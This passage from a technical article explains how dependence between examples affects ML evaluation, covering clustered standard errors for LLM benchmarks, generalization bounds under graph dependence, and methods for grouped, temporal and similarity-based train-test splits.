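They checked the method on real models by taking two classifiers and corrupting some of the better one's predictions until the two scored within half a percentage point of each other. Any significant difference was then almost certainly false. On artificial networks, the correction cut the rate of false differences by more than half, to slightly below the rate for network cross-validation. Results were similar on six networks of films linked by shared producers, where the classifiers predicted which films earned more than $60 million.

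These experiments support the correction better than the theory does. The corrected t-test still divides the variance by the number of splits, although ten overlapping test sets contain less information than ten separate ones. It also assumes that unlinked nodes have independent errors, so it would miss errors that share a hidden cause, such as a backup program that triggers false alarms across a company.

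### Questions that share a passage

Researchers test language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions. Many reading benchmarks ask several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get several of them wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposed handling this with clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences. Write s_{ic} for the score on question i in group c, and s̄ for the average score over all n questions. The clustered standard error is

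$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_{\text{usual}}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c \sum_i \sum_{j\neq i}(s_{ic}-\bar{s})(s_{jc}-\bar{s})}.$$

The product in the sum is positive if the model does better than average on both questions or worse than average on both. If scores within a passage are unrelated, the products roughly cancel, leaving the usual standard error. If scores within a passage are identical, each passage counts as a single observation. The formula requires the passages to be independent, but they can differ in their number of questions and in how strongly their scores are correlated.

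Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H are reading tests, and MGSM consists of school mathematics problems translated into several languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
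| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

The 9,622 DROP questions give about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones, because the effective sample size is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio of clustered to naive standard error. The effective sample size of RACE-H falls only a little, partly because it has only three or four questions per passage. In MGSM each problem appears ten times, so 1 + 9ρ = 1.88², where ρ is the correlation between scores on translations of the same problem. This gives a ρ of about 0.28.

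Benchmarks that generate many questions from one template can have much higher correlations. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests whether language models recommend the right maintenance for industrial machines, with about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The correlation between scores on questions from the same rule averaged 0.896 over 30 models. This gave a design effect of about 40, so several thousand questions had an effective sample size of about 130. For a model with 75% accuracy, accounting for the correlation widened the 95% margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

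Repeated judgments of the same item are another kind of group. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models judged each answer ten times. Because the models mostly repeated the same mistakes, the ten judgments gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, depending on the model and the prompt.

Clustering makes no difference if the groups hardly ever contain more than one example. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* examines data in which people compared the answers of two chatbots. Users rarely entered the same prompt twice, and for the median pair of chatbots the clustered and usual standard errors were the same to three decimal places.

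Analysts must choose the groups before using the formula. Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals* recommends grouping by the unit of randomisation, meaning whatever the benchmark's creators drew independently. If they chose passages and then wrote questions about each, the unit is the passage. For a vendor whose customers will be new networks, the unit is the network. The calculation is then simple, and software such as *evalci* (2026) can produce the intervals from per-question results.

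### Comparing models on the same questions

When two models answer the same questions, an analyst can apply Miller's formula to the difference between their scores on each question. This usually makes the comparison more precise, because questions that are hard for both models lower both scores. If the two models' scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing the scores this way halves the variance of the difference.

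Pairing does not always remove the effect of groups. If one model handles sports reports better and the other handles history better, the difference between their scores will be similar for all the questions about one passage. In *DiagnosticIQ*, the p-value from a paired test on individual questions was about a third of the p-value from a paired test on whole rules. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the models were equally good, so the question-level test made the leading model's advantage look more certain than it was.

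Leaderboards add another source of false differences, because they compare many pairs of models. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs at the 5% level. In 19% of the simulations, at least one pair appeared to differ. He also compared six real models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering 14 subjects. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before he corrected for the number of comparisons, and three did afterwards.

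For grouped questions, Mandujano Reyes recommends a statistical model that gives each group its own difficulty, the same for every language model. That shared difficulty cancels out in a comparison of two language models, so the approach doesn't account for one of them doing unusually well on particular groups, whereas Miller's formula for paired differences does.

### Error bars from only a few groups

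Clustered standard errors are estimates, and are unreliable when there are few groups. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested confidence intervals with and without clustering on simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions, where the true accuracy was known. Both kinds of interval contained the true accuracy less often than they should. One reason is that when a model gets a perfect score on a small test, its estimated standard error is zero, with or without clustering.

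Only a Bayesian method gave the right coverage at every size. It starts with a range of plausible values for the model's accuracy and for the differences between groups, then updates both with the test results. The comparison favoured this method because the simulated data came from the statistical model it assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated data from other distributions, the method's coverage was generally no worse than that of the standard intervals.

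Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, studied a similar problem in social science, where a classifier labels several texts by each person. She found that analysts need to adjust both the sample size and the degrees of freedom, which determine how much to widen an interval when its standard error comes from limited data. The 1,000 hosts come from 20 networks, so they have 19 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of networks. Anglin also favours intervals such as Wilson's, which do not assume that a measured error rate is equally likely to be too high or too low. Wilson's interval with both adjustments runs from 4.5% to 20.6%. The simple interval of 2.6% to 17.4% had about the right width but was too low at both ends.

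Resampling is another way to get an interval, but the analyst has to resample people, not texts. The cluster bootstrap repeatedly draws people at random, with all their texts, and recalculates the score each time. The hierarchical bootstrap draws people and then draws texts from each person chosen. In Anglin's simulations, the hierarchical version was more accurate when people had written a moderate number of texts, but its intervals were too wide when they had written only a few.

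### Do statistical guarantees become void?

All the intervals so far are approximations. Learning theory offers guarantees that hold for any sample size, and these are what Mandlík had in mind when he wrote that dependence renders them void. A standard example is Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent losses between 0 and 1, it states that

$$P\big(|\text{score} - \text{expected score}| \geq t\big) \leq 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

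Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and n to 1,000 gives t = 0.043. The measured error rate is therefore within 4.3 percentage points of its expected value with a probability of at least 95%.

This guarantee can fail badly if the hosts are dependent. Suppose the model gets either every host right or every host wrong in each of the 20 networks, and its true error rate is 10%. The measured error rate is then a multiple of 5%, so it falls within 4.3 points of the truth only if the model fails on exactly two networks, which happens 29% of the time. With the milder correlation of 0.3, the probability of falling within 4.3 points is about 75% under the normal approximation. Mandlík is right that nobody can rely on the original guarantee for such data.

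A weaker guarantee does allow for dependence. It uses a dependency graph, in which each example is a node. *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence* (Zhang and Amini, 2022) defines the graph so that if no edge joins two separate sets of nodes, the examples in one set are independent of those in the other. Checking the examples pair by pair is not enough to establish this. If someone tosses two fair coins and records whether they match, any two of the three results are independent of each other, but together they determine the third.

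The next step is to colour the nodes so that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour. All the examples of one colour are then independent. The chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed. The fractional chromatic number, χ_f, can be smaller because it allows overlapping sets of independent examples. Each set gets a weight between 0 and 1, the weights of the sets containing any one node must add up to 1, and χ_f is the smallest possible total weight. For example, a ring of five nodes needs three colours, but it also contains five pairs of unlinked nodes, with each node in two of the pairs. Giving every pair a weight of ½ therefore covers the ring with a total weight of 2.5.

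Each host in the 20 networks may depend on the other 49 in its network. Taking one host from each network gives a set of 20 independent hosts, and 50 such sets cover the data. No smaller total is possible, because two hosts from the same network cannot share a set, so χ_f is 50.

Zhang and Amini restate a theorem by Janson that extends Hoeffding's inequality to such graphs. For losses between 0 and 1, the two-sided version is

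$$P\big(|\text{score} - \text{expected score}| \geq t\big) \leq 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2nt^2}{\chi_f}\right).$$

The proof writes the sum of all the losses as a weighted combination of sums over independent sets. It bounds each of these sums as in Hoeffding's proof, then combines the bounds, a step that holds however strongly the sets depend on one another. In effect, n/χ_f replaces n. The 1,000 hosts then count as 20 examples, and the 95% margin grows from 4.3 points to 30.

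The guarantee still holds but has little practical use. A developer who measures an error rate of 10% learns only that the expected rate is probably below 40%. The approximate margin for the same hosts, with a correlation of 0.3, was 7.4 points. The guaranteed margin is wider partly because the graph records whether hosts may be dependent but not how strongly. Treating each network as a single example would by itself raise the approximate margin to 13 points. The rest of the difference comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which does not use the normal approximation and must also hold for error rates near 50%, where scores vary most.

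Bounds for the training process change in the same way. *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data* (Ralaivola, Szafranski and Stempfel, 2009) adapts a bound on how much a classifier's true error can exceed its training error. For dependent data, it divides the number of training examples in the bound by χ_f. Calculating χ_f exactly is infeasible for many large graphs, but χ_f is at least the size of the largest set of nodes that are all linked to one another, and at most one more than the largest number of links at any node. In the 20 networks, both limits are 50.

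If one cause affects every example, every pair of nodes has an edge. Then χ_f equals n, and the whole test set counts as a single example. The 95% margin is 136 points, which is uninformative because the rate must lie between 0 and 100%. The margin is the same even if the common cause has almost no effect. By contrast, with a correlation of 0.001 between the errors on all 1,000 hosts, the variance formula gives a design effect of only 2.

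A useful guarantee may still be possible for cases that share the same cause, like further tosses of the same coin. If the hosts' errors are independent once the cause is known, Hoeffding's inequality still gives the original margin of 4.3 points for the error rate under that cause.

### Dependence that fades with distance

Mixing conditions account for the strength of dependence. They assume that observations become nearly independent as the time between them grows, and they limit how much dependence can remain after each interval. A long series of readings then contains many nearly independent stretches, even if every reading depends slightly on every other. It is often easier to tell whether two examples are related than how strongly, and Zhang and Amini point out that the limits in mixing conditions are usually hard to determine or estimate from data.

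Abélès, Clerico and Neu (2024), in *Online-to-PAC generalization bounds under graph-mixing dependencies*, combine the two approaches. They measure distance by the number of links between two nodes and assume that dependence fades as this distance grows. Write φ_d for the most by which an example's expected loss can exceed its test loss, on average, given everything at least d links away. For losses between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

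$$\text{expected loss} - \text{test loss} \;\leq\; \min_d\left(\varphi_d + \sqrt{\frac{\chi_f^{(d)}}{2n}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}\right).$$

Here χ_f^{(d)} is the fractional chromatic number when examples in the same set must be at least d links apart. A larger d reduces the remaining dependence φ_d but leaves fewer examples in each set, so the square root grows. The bound uses the d that gives the smallest total.

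For a series of readings in time, χ_f^{(d)} is d. Suppose there are 1,000 readings and φ_d halves with each step, from 0.5 for neighbours to 0.25 at a distance of two. The bound is tightest at d = 7, where φ_d is 0.8 points and the square-root term is 10.2 points at 95% confidence. They add up to 11 points, compared with 3.9 for independent readings. Janson's bound would give no useful limit here, because every reading depends at least slightly on every other.

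The new bound helps less with the 20 networks, where two hosts are either directly linked or not connected at all. It improves on Janson's only if a host's loss depends very little on the other hosts in its network. Abélès and colleagues note that for data made up of such separate groups, the bound's dependence on the chromatic number cannot be improved in some cases.

They also describe data for which both bounds are far too pessimistic. Half the examples are independent of everything else, and the other half are all linked to one another. With 1,000 examples, χ_f is 500, and Janson's 95% margin is 96 points. Discarding the linked half leaves 500 independent examples and a margin of 6.1 points. More generally, a developer can look for the largest set of examples that are far enough apart and test on those alone, although this requires knowing the whole graph.

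Discarding data can make a score less certain even when the bound stays the same. Janson's margin is 30 points whether the test uses all 1,000 hosts or only one from each of the 20 networks. But if the true correlation is 0.3, dropping the other 980 hosts raises the standard error from 3.8 points to 6.7.

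## How can related examples be kept on one side of the split?

If a dataset records which examples are related, a developer can keep them on one side of the split with a few lines of code. If it doesn't, the developer has to infer the groups from how similar the examples are, and the inferred groups are sometimes too large to fit on one side.

### Groups with a recorded identifier

For a grouped split, the developer lists the distinct identifiers (of patients, clients or hosts), randomly assigns each one to training or test, and puts every row on the same side as its identifier. For cross-validation, the developer assigns the identifiers to K folds instead. *bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) presents software that does this for medical data. In one simulated example, 40 people have three measurements each, and each of the five folds contains 24 rows. Real groups are rarely so equal in size. If one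 client supplied a third of all the documents, that client's fold would be much larger than the others.

How well a split keeps related examples together depends on the identifier used to group them. Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer (2023), in *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*, advise actuaries to keep all rows with the same policy number or customer ID on one side. In their own example of 82,017 claims for injuries at work, the same worker may have made several claims, but the data don't identify the workers, so they had to split the claims at random. An identifier can also be too narrow. If a customer has two policies, a split by policy number may put one on each side.

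### Examples that belong to two groups

A wage record belongs to a worker and to a firm, so a split by worker leaves the same firms on both sides. *TWICE* (2026), which describes a method for predicting wages, divides the workers into five blocks and the firms into five blocks. This gives 25 cells, each used once as the test set. For each test cell, the model trains only on records whose worker and firm are both outside that cell's blocks. Each round therefore trains on 16 cells and leaves eight unused, which is 32% of the data if the records are spread evenly.

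*Multiway Cluster Robust Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2019), an econometrics paper, proposed the general scheme with K blocks of each kind. With two blocks of each kind, half the data go unused in every round. With ten, the unused share falls to 18%, but the developer has to train 100 models.

*On the use of cross-fitting in causal machine learning with correlated units* (2026) proves that related examples need not be kept on one side of the split for certain causal estimates, provided that the groups stay limited in size. These estimates, such as the effect of a treatment, use held-out predictions only as an intermediate step, and the bias from related examples becomes negligible as the dataset grows. The result does not apply to test scores. In the example of networks with ten hosts each, the bias remained even with 20,000 networks.

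When many hosts are measured on many days, each measurement belongs to two groups, its host and its day. *Inference in High-Dimensional Panel Models* (2025) splits the units (here, hosts) at random but splits time into blocks of consecutive periods, because neighbouring periods resemble each other. A developer who wants to forecast must also exclude days after the test block from the training data.

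The same problem arises when each example is a pair. Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2025), in *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL*, split measurements of how strongly drugs bind to proteins. They assign every drug and every protein to either training or test, then keep a measurement only if its drug and its protein are on the same side. If 80% of the drugs and 80% of the proteins go to training and the pairs are spread evenly, 64% of the measurements end up in training, 4% end up in the test set, and 32% are discarded.

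A split can leave related examples on both sides if it separates the wrong objects. In a student project, *Automated Identification of Drug-Drug Interactions in Pediatric Congestive Heart Failure Patients*, Miller (2017) predicted from research abstracts whether two drugs interact. He split both the abstracts and the drug pairs, so no abstract was used for both training and testing, but the same drug could still appear in a training pair and a test pair. This split is right for predicting new combinations of known drugs, but not for predicting how a new drug will interact with others. A developer needs the full two-way split only if both drugs in a future pair will be new.

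### Temporal splits and gaps

A temporal split requires a record of when each piece of information became available, which may be later than the event it describes.

Suppose the label is whether a host became infected within seven days of a measurement, and the test period starts on 1 July. The label of a host measured on 28 June depends on what happened up to 5 July. That label would not have been available on 1 July, and using it in training leaks information about the test period. Leaving the last seven days of June out of the training data prevents this. Korkmaz's software can add such a gap between the training and test periods.

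A gap also weakens the dependence between neighbouring examples. If the correlation between one day and the next is 0.9 and fades at a constant rate, it is 0.48 after a week and 0.04 after 30 days. But the gap should match the delay between the newest usable label and the first prediction, even if a longer one would weaken the dependence further. If a team retrains its model every week, a month's gap would withhold recent data that the model will have in use. It would also give the distribution more time to drift. Fissler and colleagues mention that Swiss motorways have become safer, so a model of insurance claims fitted in 2000 would do badly on data from 2015 to 2020, even if it was good when it was fitted.

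Inputs need the same care as labels. In network monitoring, a useful input is the number of different ports a computer has contacted in the last minute. Pekár and colleagues warn that such inputs must use only strictly earlier flows. An input for a test flow may draw on flows from the training period, because the operator will have those too.

### Splits by host, site or network

Groups are often nested, with flows inside hosts and hosts inside networks, so the developer has to split at the level where future cases will be new. Repeated connections from one device to the same service are often nearly identical, so Pekár and colleagues describe a split that keeps each network address on one side. A stricter version separates providers, for instance by training a video-streaming detector on YouTube traffic and testing it on Vimeo traffic.

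A model that will run on new networks should be tested on entire held-out networks, not just on held-out hosts. Medical data can be grouped at similar levels, and Korkmaz's software can hold out a person, a laboratory batch or an entire study. Holding out larger units leaves fewer of them for training and makes the score less certain. Some related examples, such as those from streaming boxes infected before sale, can be on different networks, so holding out entire networks may not keep them on one side of the split.

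### Similarity graphs

Without identifiers, a developer can try to recover the groups from the examples themselves:

1. Choose a distance d that is small for related examples.
2. Choose a threshold τ, and link two examples if d(x, x′) < τ.
3. Find the connected components, which are sets of examples joined by chains of links.
4. Assign each component as a whole to training or test.

Two members of a component need not be similar to each other. A program may have changed so much over 20 versions that the first and last look unrelated, but each version resembles the next, so all 20 belong to the same component. After step 4, no test example has a link to a training example.

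If the data already record the links, the developer can start from step 3. *Building a Dataset for Music Sample Identification* (2026) uses a graph whose links are annotations of sampling. Splitting the links at random put the same node in different sets, so the paper splits the components instead. Components differ in size, so 80% of the components may contain much more or less than 80% of the links. A missing annotation can also make one component look like two, which may end up on opposite sides of the split.

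A more common difficulty is that nearly all the examples are connected, which leaves few for the other side of the split. When Steshin (2023) linked molecules with similar structures in *Lo-Hi*, 95% of them fell into one component.

In a toy graph, hosts A1 to A5 are all linked to one another, as are hosts B1 to B5, and one more link joins A5 to B1. The 21 links connect all ten hosts into a single component, so step 4 puts them all on the same side of the split and leaves the other side empty.

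The developer can instead split the hosts by cluster, training on the A hosts and testing on the B hosts. This cuts one link, whereas a random split in half would cut nearly 12 on average. But B1 still has a close relative, A5, in the training set. Deleting A5 removes the last direct link between the two sets and leaves four training hosts and five test hosts.

Deleting A5 doesn't make the two sides independent. A1 to A4 resemble A5, and A5 resembles B1, so if the chain reflects a common source, all nine remaining hosts still share it. If the link between A5 and B1 was a coincidence, the cut was harmless, so there was no need to delete A5. The developer can't determine which is true from the graph alone.

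### How Refnd divides a large component

Refnd, the program that Lavertu and colleagues used to split their peptides, automates these steps. Comparing every pair of their 11,059 peptides would take about 61 million comparisons, and a million examples would need 500 billion. Refnd instead uses a search structure called HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), which finds an example's neighbours by moving step by step towards closer examples, so the work for n examples grows roughly as n log n instead of n². The search can miss links between similar examples, and a few test peptides still shared more than the chosen limit of 50% sequence identity with a training peptide.

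Refnd can assign whole components or first break them into communities, which are sets of examples with many links inside and few to the outside. It finds these with the Leiden algorithm. *ReLaG* (2026) describes a similar method and gives the quantity that its version of the algorithm maximises:

$$\sum_c \left[e_c - \gamma\,\frac{n_c(n_c-1)}{2}\right].$$

Here e_c is the number of links inside community c, n_c is its number of examples, and γ sets how dense a community has to be. For the toy graph, keeping all ten hosts together gives 21 − 45γ. Separating the clusters gives 20 − 20γ, which is larger if γ is above 0.04, the density of links between the clusters (1 of 25 possible links). *ReLaG* sets γ to the probability of a link between two unrelated examples, so a lone link between two dense clusters can count as chance.

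Refnd treats such a link as possible leakage. After assigning the communities, it can delete every training example linked to a test example (A5 in the toy graph). Lavertu and colleagues expect this to remove few examples, because communities have few outside links. In their experiment, however, the training, validation and test sets together contained about 8,870 peptides on average, so about a fifth of the data were lost.

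### GraphPart, Lo-Hi and DataSAIL

Biologists long deleted related sequences until no two similar ones remained anywhere in the dataset. In the toy graph, this would leave two of the ten hosts. Teufel, Gíslason and colleagues (2023) point out in *GraphPart* that related sequences can stay if they are on the same side of the split. Their program compares all pairs, then merges the most similar examples into clusters, but skips any merger that would make a cluster larger than a fold should be. With two folds of five, it would leave A and B as separate clusters. It then distributes the clusters so that each fold has a similar mix of labels.

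GraphPart then looks for links between folds. If an example has more links to another fold than to its own, GraphPart moves it to that fold. A5 has four links to its own fold and one to the other, so it stays. Finally, GraphPart deletes the examples with the most links across folds until no links between folds remain. On RNA data, it kept more than 95% of the sequences, while the older approach deleted most of them.

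Teufel and colleagues explain why clustering programs such as CD-HIT and MMseqs2 don't guarantee that sequences in different clusters are dissimilar. These programs compare each sequence with one representative of a cluster, not with all its members. Suppose the threshold is a distance of 1 and two representatives are at positions 0 and 2 on a line. A sequence at 0.8 joins the first cluster and one at 1.2 joins the second, although they are only 0.4 apart.

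Lo-Hi looks for the smallest possible number of deletions. Write y_v^i = 1 if example v goes to side i, and 0 otherwise. The program solves

$$\max \sum_i\sum_v y_v^i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i y_v^i \le 1,\quad y_u^i + y_v^j \le 1,\quad \sum_v y_v^i \ge b_i.$$

The sum being maximised is the number of examples kept. The first condition puts each example on at most one side, and an example on no side is deleted. The second applies to every pair of linked examples u and v and every pair of different sides i and j, so no link crosses the split. The third requires each side i to have at least b_i examples. If each side of the toy graph must have at least four hosts, the solution deletes either A5 or B1.

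This exact version was fast enough for about 100 molecules but too slow for 6,000. Steshin therefore clustered similar molecules first and had the program assign whole clusters. For a 90:10 split, this method deleted 1.5% of one dataset and 3.8% of another. A simpler method makes an ordinary split by chemical structure, then deletes test molecules that are too similar to training ones. It deleted 17.0% and 14.2% of the same datasets.

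DataSAIL, the program by Joeres and colleagues, uses degrees of similarity instead of a threshold. It tries to minimise the total similarity between examples on different sides:

$$L = \sum_{\text{pairs on different sides}} \mathrm{sim}(x, x').$$

The developer sets the size of each side and can require a similar mix of labels. Joeres and colleagues prove that this splitting problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. DataSAIL therefore groups the examples into a fixed number of clusters and divides the clusters between the sides. In one test, 50 clusters were enough for a good split, and using more than 150 brought no improvement.

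For single examples, DataSAIL deletes nothing. If similarity in the toy graph is 1 for linked hosts and 0 for the others, DataSAIL separates the clusters and leaves the link between A5 and B1 crossing the split. A low total similarity across the split doesn't rule out very close relatives on opposite sides. With 900 training examples and 100 test examples, 90,000 pairs cross the split, so raising their average similarity from 0.30 to 0.31 adds 900 to the total, while an exact copy on the other side adds at most 1. Clustering first will usually keep copies together, though the objective doesn't require it.

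*Addendum* (Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina, 2026) compares DataSAIL with splits that other researchers designed for particular datasets. One of these splits limits the match between proteins in training and in the other sets to 50%. DataSAIL's split of the same data had a slightly lower scaled total (0.428 against 0.448) but no such limit. On a dataset of protein pairs, the specially designed split had the lower total, 0.0068 against DataSAIL's 0.0140.

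| Program | Goal | Computing cost | Data lost | Toy graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refnd | Separate communities, then remove direct links | About n log n | Training examples linked to test examples | Deletes A5 |
| GraphPart | Balanced folds without links between them | All pairs | Examples with links across folds | Deletes A5 or B1 |
| Lo-Hi | Fewest deletions | All pairs, then a hard optimisation | As few as it can manage | Deletes A5 or B1 |
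| DataSAIL | Least total similarity across the split | All pairs, then a small optimisation | None, except mixed pairs | Keeps all hosts and one link |

The optimisation can take longer than the comparisons. In tests by Joeres and colleagues, DataSAIL was the slowest program but finished every dataset, while Lo-Hi had no result for one of them after 12 hours. *De Novo Structure Prediction from Tandem Mass Spectra*, a review, puts Lo-Hi's practical limit at about 50,000 molecules.

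### Choosing the threshold

If the similarity threshold is too strict, related examples are not linked and may end up on opposite sides of the split, and if it is too loose, nearly everything joins one component. GraphPart keeps most sequences as the similarity limit falls, until a critical point where it has to delete so many that entire folds disappear. DataSAIL has no threshold, but its split still depends on the similarity measure.

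Using several kinds of relation makes large components more likely. For example, a graph of all the relations between Mandlík's domains has larger components than a graph of any one kind of relation. *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora* (2026) compares the separate graphs with their union for procedural documents.

Sometimes the intended use suggests a similarity threshold. For drugs, Steshin used a study in which 143 experts from regulatory authorities judged whether pairs of molecules were similar. At a score of about 0.4 on a common similarity scale from 0 to 1, half of them considered the molecules dissimilar. A drug company looking for a molecule it can patent has a reason to test on molecules that score below this against every training molecule. When one well-known HIV dataset was split the usual way, by grouping molecules with the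 same basic framework, 56% of test molecules still had a training neighbour above 0.4.

Lavertu and colleagues suggest a more general method. The developer collects examples from the setting where the model will run and measures how far each is from its nearest training example. The developer then sets the threshold so that test examples are at similar distances from their nearest training examples. This requires no labels, but it requires a representative sample of future cases.

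### Must every test group be new?

Lavertu and colleagues state that a proper test set must contain only examples whose sources are absent from training. This is right when a model will be used on new groups, such as new families of peptides, but not when a security team will use it to label the remaining hosts in its own networks. Joeres and colleagues warn that DataSAIL's splits give overly pessimistic results when future data will resemble the training data.

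Steshin's benchmark includes both situations. The first task is the search for a new drug, where every test molecule is unlike all the training molecules. The second comes after chemists have found a promising molecule, when they make small changes to it and want to know which ones help. For this task, the test set contains clusters of at least five similar molecules, and for each cluster Steshin deliberately keeps exactly one similar molecule in the training set. Chemprop, a neural network, was best at the first task, and the support vector machine, a simpler method, was generally best at the second.

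The advice on matching distances is therefore sounder than the rule about absent sources. But a strict threshold can't match every use. If 30% of future hosts will come from known networks and 70% from new ones, a split that keeps related examples on one side estimates the error for only the 70%. In the example of 20 networks, the error is 1.10 for known networks and 5.21 for new ones, so the average error in use would be about 3.98.

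### Hiding labels and links in a network

In a network, moving an example to the test set doesn't remove it from its neighbours' inputs. In a graph neural network, for instance, each node repeatedly combines its own features with those of its neighbours, a process called message passing. The information the developer must hide depends on what the model will predict.

If the model will label more nodes in a known network, the developer hides the test nodes' labels but keeps their features and links, since these will be available when the model is used. If the model will label new nodes, the developer removes the test nodes and all their links before training, then restores them for the test. The *Dataset Splitting* tutorial for PyTorch Geometric, a widely used software library, gives new customers of an online shop as a case that needs its own split instead of the standard random one.

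If a model will predict links, the developer has to remove the test links from its input, because otherwise the input contains the answers. The tutorial uses a network with eight nodes and seven links. It reserves one link for validation, which guides the choice of settings, and one for the test. During training and validation, messages pass only along the other five links. During the test, they can also pass along the validation link, but never along the test link. Each evaluation set also includes a pair of nodes without a link, so that the model has to distinguish linked pairs from unlinked ones. If the software stores a two-way link as two entries, the developer has to hide both.

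Hiding a test link does not help if a feature computed earlier still reflects it, so the developer has to recompute such features after hiding the links. In the tutorial's network, node 3 has links to nodes 0, 1 and 6, and node 1 has links to nodes 3 and 4. Suppose the test link joins nodes 1 and 3, and the developer stored each node's number of links as a feature before hiding it. Node 3 then has a stored count of three but only two visible links, and node 1 has a stored count of two but only one visible link. The counts match for every other node, so a model that compares stored counts with visible links can infer that the missing link joins nodes 1 and 3.

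Labels can leak through features in the same way. In Korkmaz's example with 40 people, the ordinary inputs were mostly noise, and the model had an AUC of 0.54. When Korkmaz added each person's average outcome over all three measurements as a feature, the AUC rose to 0.92, even though the split still kept each person's data on one side. The average for a test person included the labels the model was supposed to predict. A feature such as the share of a host's neighbours that are malicious has the same fault if it counts test labels.

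Some datasets consist of many small pieces of one large network, and the pieces can overlap. *GraphInfer-Bench* (2026) identifies nodes by their numbers in the original network, so it can detect two copies of a piece even if their nodes have been renumbered. For one task, it also drops a piece if the nodes it shares with another make up at least half of the distinct nodes in the two. This limit is loose enough that two ten-node pieces can share six nodes and both stay, since six is only 43% of their 14 distinct nodes. They may then end up on opposite sides of the split.

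### The inner split for tuning

The inner split, which sets aside validation data for choosing a model's settings or deciding when to stop training, should follow the same rule as the outer one.

Suppose again that every host is infected in half of all networks and none is infected in the other half. One candidate model copies the label of the most similar training host. Another uses a general sign of infection and is right 80% of the time in any network. With a random inner split, the first model has zero error and is selected, but it is wrong half the time in the outer test on new networks. An inner split by network would have given errors of about 50% for the first model and 20% for the second.

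The developer first sets the outer test groups aside, then divides the remaining groups into inner training and validation sets and recomputes any feature that depends on labels or links. For a temporal split, the validation period follows the inner training period, with the same gap between them as the one before the test period. Pekár and colleagues note that ordinary random cross-validation does not preserve this time order. Lavertu and colleagues used each splitting method twice, first to set aside the test set and then to divide the rest, so they decided when to stop training their neural network by its performance on separate families.

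With cross-validation, strict separation means choosing the settings afresh for every outer fold. Korkmaz's software does this. In the example with 40 people, it chose penalties on model complexity of 0.928, 0.838 and 0.003 in three folds, a variation one might expect when there is almost nothing to learn. Steshin recommends tuning on the first of three splits and using the same settings for the other two, which takes less computation. For the search for new drugs, however, the three splits rotate the same three parts of the data, so molecules used to choose the settings in the first split later become test molecules. This could make the later scores slightly optimistic.

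Holding out separate inner groups also leaves less data for fitting. With 20 networks and five outer folds, 16 networks remain for training. Four inner folds then leave 12 networks to fit each candidate, and the settings that work best with 12 may be too restrictive for a final model trained on all 20.

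## How can both sides keep the distribution the model will meet?

Keeping related examples on one side of a split can leave a test set that differs from the cases the model will be used on. It may have too many large groups or too few cases of one class, and some links between its examples may be missing. Complete separation also leaves the test set with no cases from groups in the training data, even when many future cases will come from those groups. Developers can choose the groups more carefully, allow a set amount of overlap, or keep the random split and correct its score.

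### Group sizes

*The Story of a Bad Train-Test Split* describes how component splitting went wrong at Taboola, a company that recommends online content. Its model used only item titles, and the team wanted to add thumbnail images. Many items share a title or a stock photo, so the team decided that no title or thumbnail should appear on both sides of the split. They picked a random row, found every row connected to it through shared titles and thumbnails, and moved the whole component to the test set. They repeated this until the test set was large enough.

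The first sign of trouble was that the old model did better on the test items than on the items it had trained on, and its score changed a lot with the size of the test set. This happened because the team chose components by picking rows at random. A component with 100 rows was 100 times as likely to contain a given pick as a component with one row, so the test set had too many large components. When it held 15% of the rows, it held only 4% of the components, which made the average test component about four times as large as the average training component.

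The team fixed this by picking components at random instead of rows, which gives every component the same chance of selection. This keeps the mix of component sizes right on average, but a single split can still be unrepresentative. If one component holds 30% of the rows and the developer picks 15% of the components, the test set will usually contain about 10% of the rows, but about 40% if it includes the largest component. Drawing separately from small, medium and large components makes such uneven splits less likely, although a single very large component must still go entirely to one side.

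A shift in group sizes can also change the class proportions. Jensen and Neville use the term degree disparity for data in which objects of different classes tend to have different numbers of links. In their film data, American studios had made more films than foreign studios had. If the task were to classify studios as American or foreign, a test set full of large components would contain too many American studios.

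Some features also depend on group size. The highest receipts among a studio's films tend to rise with the number of films, because there are more chances of a hit. If the test set has studios with more films than those in the training set, this feature will have higher values there, even if the films are no more successful on average.

### Missing links

Dividing a network into two separate networks amounts to taking a sample for each side, and a sample of a network can differ from the whole in its structure. Ahmed, Neville and Kompella (2012), in *Network Sampling Designs for Relational Classification*, measured how much this matters. They took two networks of scientific papers linked by citations (2,708 and 3,312 papers) and a Facebook network of 7,315 users, and drew samples containing between 10% and 80% of the nodes in four ways:

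- Node sampling picks nodes at random and keeps the links between them.
- Edge sampling picks links at random and keeps the nodes at both ends.
- Edge sampling with induction does the same, then restores all the other links between the chosen nodes.
- Forest fire sampling starts at a random node, follows a random number of its links, and does the same from each node it reaches.

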